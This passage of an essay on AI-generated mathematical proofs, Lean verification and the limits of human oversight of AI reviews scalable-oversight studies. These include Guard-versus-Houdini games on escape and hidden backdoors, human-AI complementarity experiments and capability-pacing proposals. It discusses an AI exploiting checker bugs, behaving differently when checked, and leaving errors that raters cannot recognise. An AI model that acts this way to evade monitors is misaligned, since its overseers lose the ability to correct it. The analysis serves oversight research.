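The next month, the computer scientist Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The three withdrawn manuscripts add little to that record by themselves, because even if errors had nothing to do with Lean, all three would have come from the manuscripts without code about one time in six. How Lean works is a better reason to trust the certificates.

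But the Lean code in a manuscript does not always check the main result. Buzzard found that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems did not contain the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main result had been checked. Buzzard expected the remaining tests to succeed and complained only that nobody had run them on many of the manuscripts.

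Checking the logic also went much faster than reading. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years, and her first reaction, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), was that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". The manuscript had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson thought that people had understood almost none of the released proofs at that point.

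### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple estimate gives each number x a 1 in ln x chance of being prime. It predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

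On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answered four questions that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier.

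| Question | Evidence | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it | People |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people got the same result | Software that people ran |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two comparison programs found a match | Software |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted the proof | Software |

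Only the first question required mathematical judgment, and people had answered it before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Because nobody had found the proof yet, they could not have adjusted the statement to fit it, which makes the statement much better evidence than one written alongside the proof.

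The last question matters because a program that searches hard for a proof might find a bug in the checker instead. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit remaining flaws. The communities therefore used several checkers written in different programming languages, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The communities also checked an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

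Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all five theorems in the release, which include a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that an independent checker accepted nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results. On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length. The shorter proof also passed, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked both versions separately.

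It is difficult to say how much Alpöge contributed, because nobody has published a comparable attempt by Claude without him. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that he had worked with Claude for months, while OpenAI's model had produced most of its results from a single prompt.

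### Does anyone understand the proof?

Probably nobody yet understands the whole argument. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how "digested" they were. He ranked a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first because people could already read it. He ranked the Riemann proof last, although he pointed out that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge about it.

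Rubinstein has begun writing a readable guide to the original hypothesis with three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements, but it proves none of them outright. The shorter Lean version should help, since it has 76,000 lines and people have written much longer formal proofs by hand.

Earlier in 2026, a lesser result about the same function had been checked in a more traditional way. Claude found the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the argument to understand it while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. With the full hypothesis, people left understanding the argument until after it had been certified.

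This order affects what mathematicians can do next, though it makes little difference to whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere. In a September post about the equations of fluid flow, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. Aaronson expects that people will need years to explain the Riemann argument and reconstruct it for themselves, while more AI results keep arriving.

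### A faster way to connect a network

In another result from the same week, people did more of the checking themselves. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable, the cheapest set of links that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had wanted a method that always finds it in linear time, meaning that twice as many possible links take about twice as long. They had one method that relied on random choices, and another that didn't but was very slightly slower than linear.

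On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) gave a linear-time method for finding minimum spanning trees without random choices, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson's wife, Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

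The problem is a good example of the asymmetry between checking an answer and finding one. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have had a linear-time way to check that a proposed tree has the lowest total weight. They then looked for more than thirty years for an equally fast way to find such a tree without random choices.

Other researchers could build on the simplified argument right away, which is difficult to do with a long proof nobody has read. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) adapted part of it before the end of November. An earlier follow-up had shown that 944 cost comparisons per possible link are always enough. Zadeh cut that to 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641.

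Khanna and his colleagues could check the argument because they were experts in the field. People contribute by verifying and simplifying such proofs, but this takes much of the skill needed to find them, which researchers have so far built by finding proofs themselves. If new researchers mostly verify and simplify AI proofs, they may develop less of that skill, just as the programmers who let AI write their code learned less about the library.

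### How long joint work may last

In the essay *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, August 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described mathematicians and AI as partners. He compared the AI of the time to a pretty good PhD student who knows a huge amount and codes brilliantly but needs "direction, encouragement and verification". He wrote that each side could still prove theorems the other couldn't, and that they were strongest together.

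Fortnow left open how long this would last. He defined "Math AGI" as the point at which, with rare exceptions, no person can solve a problem that AI can't. He noted that chess had only a short centaur moment, but thought mathematics might never fully reach Math AGI.

New PhD students used to ask him how they could compete with the best people in the field. He told them that even the best have limited time, so some problems would be left over. He found that argument hard to make about AI, which can work on many problems at once. That ability weakens a common reason for expecting people to still have useful work after machines surpass them.

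Two of the three things Fortnow's PhD student needed had become less necessary by late November. OpenAI's model had produced most of its October results with little direction, and Lean was doing much of the verification. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of another major conjecture, VP≠VNP, and OpenAI released its own within hours. Aaronson's first impression was that the methods looked similar. This suggests such results depend more on the models than on which mathematicians work with them, though two proofs are weak evidence.

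Some mathematicians see a lasting role for themselves in understanding mathematics. Aaronson wrote that they would be satisfied only when they could explain the ideas themselves, and Fortnow ended his essay by calling that understanding "a human endeavor". That may give people a reason to keep doing mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI will need their help to find or check new proofs.

Others report that the new tools already help them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the mathematician Mitchell Taylor uses AI and Lean to verify and improve his own papers, and gives instructions for colleagues who subscribe to a leading AI model. The benefit is clear, but his account doesn't show how much he adds to what the AI can do.

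### Checking software

Software is harder to check than mathematics because people rarely write down exactly what a program should do. Tests cover only some cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code.

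In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster. Both results could have been chance. METR thought its figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The models have improved a great deal since then, so neither trial is a good guide to how much AI speeds up developers today.

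Developers can't get very large gains if they still read all the code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Someone who reviewed 400 lines an hour, which is quick for careful work, for ten hours a day would have read 44,000 lines in that time. That is 8 percent of the new version if it was about as long as the original. Software must have done most of the checking during those 11 days.

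A rewrite suits this approach unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so they can check both versions. Rust's compiler also rejects many common memory errors. A new program has no old version to match and no test suite built up over years.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent left more time to read the code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reported that the rewrite took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. At the same 400 lines an hour, reading all of it would have taken about 26 hours of work each working day. The one engineer who drove most of the project could not have done that, but three or four full-time reviewers could have.

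Passing the tests is a weaker standard than satisfying the people who maintain a program. In another METR study from 2026, maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected roughly half. The changes came from older models, which had no chance to revise their work after criticism as a human developer normally would, but the tests still missed things that experienced people cared about.

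Programmers can get closer to the certainty of mathematics by proving that a program meets a precise specification. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of effort. AI should greatly reduce the effort such proofs take. Somebody would still have to write the specification, and a program that meets it may still do something nobody wanted.

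### Who checks now

Programs do nearly all the step-by-step checking of the largest AI proofs, and AI often helps to run them. Rubinstein ran the first of his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool based on the same AI that had found the proof. This is less circular than it seems, because a checker's result doesn't depend on who runs it. He published the scripts, and other people independently got the same result.

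AI also checks people's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo wrote without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its going online, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues turned thousands of pages of human proofs into 43.1 million lines of Lean. In doing so, they found an issue in a published argument and had to take another route.

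People now rely mainly on the definitions and on the checking programs. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had written and vetted the definitions beforehand. For the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions are in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. He thought the system's success in proving the statement was the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable, since most mistakes would have made the theorem false, but the evidence is indirect.

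Such cases could become common. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. If AI writes definitions faster than people can read them, more results will depend on definitions that nobody has checked.

The checkers also need computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. An outside checker who depends on the company for equipment is not entirely independent. Waterloo and MIT, by contrast, could check the Riemann proof on their own.

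No check on explanations is as strong as Lean's check on proofs. In a paper Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the theorem can still be correct, but someone who studies the written proof is not studying the argument that Lean checked. Anyone who learns the Riemann proof from an AI-written guide runs a similar risk, unless she understands enough of the mathematics to notice the guide's errors.

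## What the record implies for human oversight of AI

The argument that oversight will stay workable has three premises.

1. People need some level of ability to oversee an AI system.
2. Tools raise people's ability.
3. Tools raise it fast enough to keep people at the level that oversight requires.

The conclusion follows only if "ability" means the same thing throughout the argument. The second premise is mostly true of how a person and a tool perform together, since people with a good tool usually do better than people without one. But an overseer needs some ability that doesn't come from the system she is checking, and tools improve that much less reliably. Go professionals gained some of this independent ability from training with programs, while the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot lost some.

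Chess and forecasting are mostly evidence about the third premise. Chess players improved, but engines improved much faster. Weather forecasters stayed ahead of individual models for a long time because they could use each improved model in their own forecasts. Computer-checked proofs are evidence about the first premise, because they let people establish that a theorem was true without being able to find the proof or even follow it. If oversight requires little ability, it matters much less that people are falling behind.

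### How much ability an overseer needs

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. They expect such a reviewer to end up approving decisions without really checking them, or her employer to lose out to a competitor with weaker safeguards. They prefer controls between having a person approve everything and leaving safety to the AI.

Suppose a shop lets an AI system handle refunds. The shop can give the system access to the refund account but not to the payroll, which security engineers call least privilege. It can hold each refund for a day so a manager can cancel it. It can have ordinary software stop all refunds once the day's total passes €5,000, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall. It can also have someone audit a random sample of past refunds.

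A manager can do all of this without handling refunds as well as the AI does, though she needs some knowledge of refunds for the audit. If she checks 200 refunds at random and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1.5 percent. If she would recognize only half of the mistakes, she can be equally confident only that the rate is below 3 percent, and if she would recognize none of them, the audit tells her nothing about the rate.

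The other controls have gaps too. An automatic stop responds only to what somebody thought to measure. Nobody can reverse the release of a customer's private data. And an AI system that runs a company's computers needs broad access to be useful.

Somebody also has to judge whether the controls work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the diagnosis. Someone who knew how doctors treat sepsis could have spotted this, but not from the accuracy scores alone.

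Outside auditors of AI companies face a harder version of the same problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take METR's word for those conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about it.

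Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to improve and the market to punish companies that control their AI badly. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its license and fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo. Such penalties work when a failure is as visible as a car crash, but less well when customers and regulators can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. An overseer doesn't have to match the system, but either she or someone she has good reason to trust must be able to tell when a result is bad and when a control isn't working.

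### Help from other AI

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. These methods are hard to test because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the method gave the right verdict. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that it is unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained with such a method seems to be misbehaving. The system may be wrong, or the overseer may not understand what it is doing.

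In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a partial way around the testing problem. Researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get good answers with the model's help, without consulting the experts. The researchers then judge those answers by comparing them with the experts' answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early oversight experiment in which participants answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than either the model alone or people alone. But the design needs experts who are better than the AI, and they are getting harder to find.

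Two years later, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in computer code. It found more errors than individual people did. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with it did not outperform the AI alone. The person mainly threw out some of the reported errors that weren't real. This is useful because a reviewer can face many false alarms when real errors are rare, but it doesn't catch any errors the model missed.

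### Weaker AI overseeing stronger AI

People who use one AI system to help them oversee another have to be able to trust the first. One proposed solution is a chain in which a weak model that people already trust checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play games in which one side, the "Guard", oversees the other, the "Houdini". They used the results to give every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. The difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's predicts how often the Guard wins.

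They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, g, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to follow a line with two flat ends:

- E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂
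- E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows

The slope α is how many in-game rating points a model gains for each point of general ability. A simple counting game showed all three stages. In the four oversight games, the important comparison was between the Guard's slope and the Houdini's.

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
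|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behavior in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column assumes a chain with the best possible number of steps. A 400-point gap means the stronger model's answer would win about 91 percent of the votes. The figure for debate is much higher than the others but barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

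Adding steps helps only up to a point. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and both slopes are 1. With a 400-point gap in general ability, a single step succeeds 36 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64 percent of the time, and both succeed 41 percent of the time. With four steps, each is more likely to succeed, but all four succeed only 33 percent of the time.

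Even a small failure rate adds up if people have to repeat the oversight process. If each round had a 1 percent chance of failing, and one failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 69 rounds.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about today's AI. No people took part, the models were only playing roles, and the estimates assume that linear trends fitted to models from 2025 and earlier will continue. Some details are also less worrying than the table. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because they produced working code more often, but they were no better at getting it past the Guard.

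The more useful finding is that the slopes differ greatly between games, so people's choice of task can matter as much as their skill. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system does, though such tasks are hard to find.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people could improve on an AI that was better than they were overall. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked raters to decide whether each was accurate. Judgments by careful human raters were treated as correct. The AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed.

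When the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, people decided instead. This applied to 280 sentences, about one in seven. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of those sentences, and a vote among several people was right on 71.3 percent.

| Who judged the sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
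| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The human contribution in the last row is 3.6 points, which means people removed nearly 30 percent of the AI's errors. This is one of the few clear cases where people improved on the results of an AI that was stronger than they were overall. It worked because people judged only the cases where they were better than the AI, an arrangement much like the one Agarwal and colleagues worked out for hospitals.

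The kind of help mattered a great deal. The best kind showed individual raters the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its conclusion. When the AI was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5 percent without the evidence and 64.0 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching about 85 percent, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Verdicts with a confidence score had the same harmful effect. Showing two AI arguments for opposite conclusions neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored the lengthy text.

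Some of the improvement in the last row probably came from practice, because the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part again. In a later round, practiced raters working without help brought the combined score to 90.3 percent. By then, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people do worse. The researchers also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they scored, which slightly inflates the result. They call complementarity a "moving target" because the best division of work changes as people and AI improve.

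Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become better, partly because people are the source of information about what people value. A critic could object that a sufficiently good AI could predict what a panel of people would decide, making the panel unnecessary, and that training people to be more "accurate" about their values may be hopeless because they contradict themselves and change their answers when the wording changes. I think the first objection goes too far, because somebody would still have to compare the predictions with real panels from time to time. But those checks would take far fewer people than rating everything, and they would show only what people want, without giving them the skill to tell whether they had got it.

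### Confidence fails on harder tasks

The fact-checking result depended on the AI's ability to identify when it was likely to be wrong. In two 2026 follow-ups, again with Rishub Jain as corresponding author, this dependence turned out to be a serious limitation.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the final test, GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9 percent and people alone scored 49.9 percent. Dividing the questions between them by confidence raised the score to 69.3 percent, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from no improvement.

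On the questions about deception, using the AI's confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones worked no better than chance. The researchers also split questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. For deception, this produced questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but never about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

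Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People, judging by vote, were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of the items, people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

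Nobody knew whether to believe the person or the AI, and none of the methods the researchers tried came close to solving this. Across 260 combinations of data and settings, even the best rule for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Part of the 12.7 percent may also be luck, because someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of the AI's errors, and no rule can identify lucky guesses in advance.

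AI help made people worse at the part of the job that matters most, answering correctly when the AI is wrong. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people gave the right answer 36.7 percent of the time without help, but only 20.6 percent of the time when they saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet. Their overall score hardly changed because they agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, so an employer who tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

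Both studies used paid online participants, and experts might do better. Shi and colleagues also didn't assign people to the different kinds of help at random, and they chose tasks on which AI did fairly badly. Their results still give a good reason to keep people involved, because an ordinary person provided more independent judgment than a second AI did. The people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model.

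### Where older tools are a poor guide

Calculators and chess engines don't act strategically toward their users. A faulty calculator makes the same mistake whether or not anyone is checking. A sufficiently capable AI system with aims of its own might behave differently when it is checked, and Jain and colleagues give this as a reason not to fully trust AI raters. My earlier arithmetic about rare errors assumed that a reviewer catches a fixed share of them. If the system's errors were the ones she was least likely to notice, she might catch almost none of them, however well she did in tests.

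This can happen without any strategy on the AI's part. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and an answer that only looks right gets the same reward as one that is right. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error, and raters can recognize 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the model is much better, but the raters can't recognize any of the 20 that remain. Chess engines, by contrast, learned from the results of games, so moves that merely looked good to people earned no reward.

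AI is also advancing faster. People could improve on chess engines for 10 to 20 years, and aviation had decades to develop its training and accident investigations. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. He runs one of those companies, Anthropic, but the speed is hard to dispute. People who need years to learn a skill or build an institution have less time than in most of the older cases.

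In other ways the record gives too pessimistic a picture of AI oversight. Overseers can partly choose their task, whereas chess players could not change the game. They can require a proof along with an answer, or divide a project into parts whose results people can test. They can also shape the institution they work in, for example by paying people to practice unaided or by planting errors to keep reviewers alert. Before using a system, they can test a copy of it many times, as the researchers who beat KataGo did.

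Most of these choices require money or time, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about less safe competitors applies to all of them. A company that insists on checkable work may lose customers to one that doesn't. That risk is an argument for rules that bind every company, and it is why the heads of two leading AI companies have begun asking for shared limits on AI itself.

### Holding the machine back

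If tools can't raise people's ability fast enough, developers could slow AI's progress instead. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

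The proposal's effect depends on how it defines human ability. If ability means unaided skill, people will hardly improve enough to loosen the limits. In 2014, the best chess engines were about 400 rating points ahead of the human record. A rule that froze that gap would have kept engines at their 2014 strength ever since, because nobody has broken the record. If ability means what people can do with AI, the limits would loosen whenever AI improved and so would restrain very little. A useful definition would have to be based on how well people can oversee AI with whatever tools they can still trust.

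OpenAI suggested a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it earlier that month. For each piece of text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the actual continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score.

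Perplexity can track the progress of AI, but it is a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting text than quite small language models. Those models were much worse than people at most useful work, so a model's lead in perplexity doesn't show how hard the model is to oversee.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's scores and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. That seems to me a serious weakness, because a company could put more effort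 into that stage and obey the limit while its models kept getting harder to oversee.

Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies less on a single number. He considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The legislation he outlines would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit outside evaluators who work inside the company. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and establish a way of pacing the most advanced models.

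He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve security and alignment. Six weeks may be enough to make progress on those. But it is far too short for people to become much better overseers, since the accountants who had lost a single skill needed about two years to recover it.

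Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Such a limit needs a direct measure of oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* moves toward one by proposing to publish figures on how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do.

Companies could test whether human reviewers catch AI errors by planting known errors in the AI's work, as airports do with baggage screeners. But the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the ones the AI makes itself, and creating them will take more skill with every new model.
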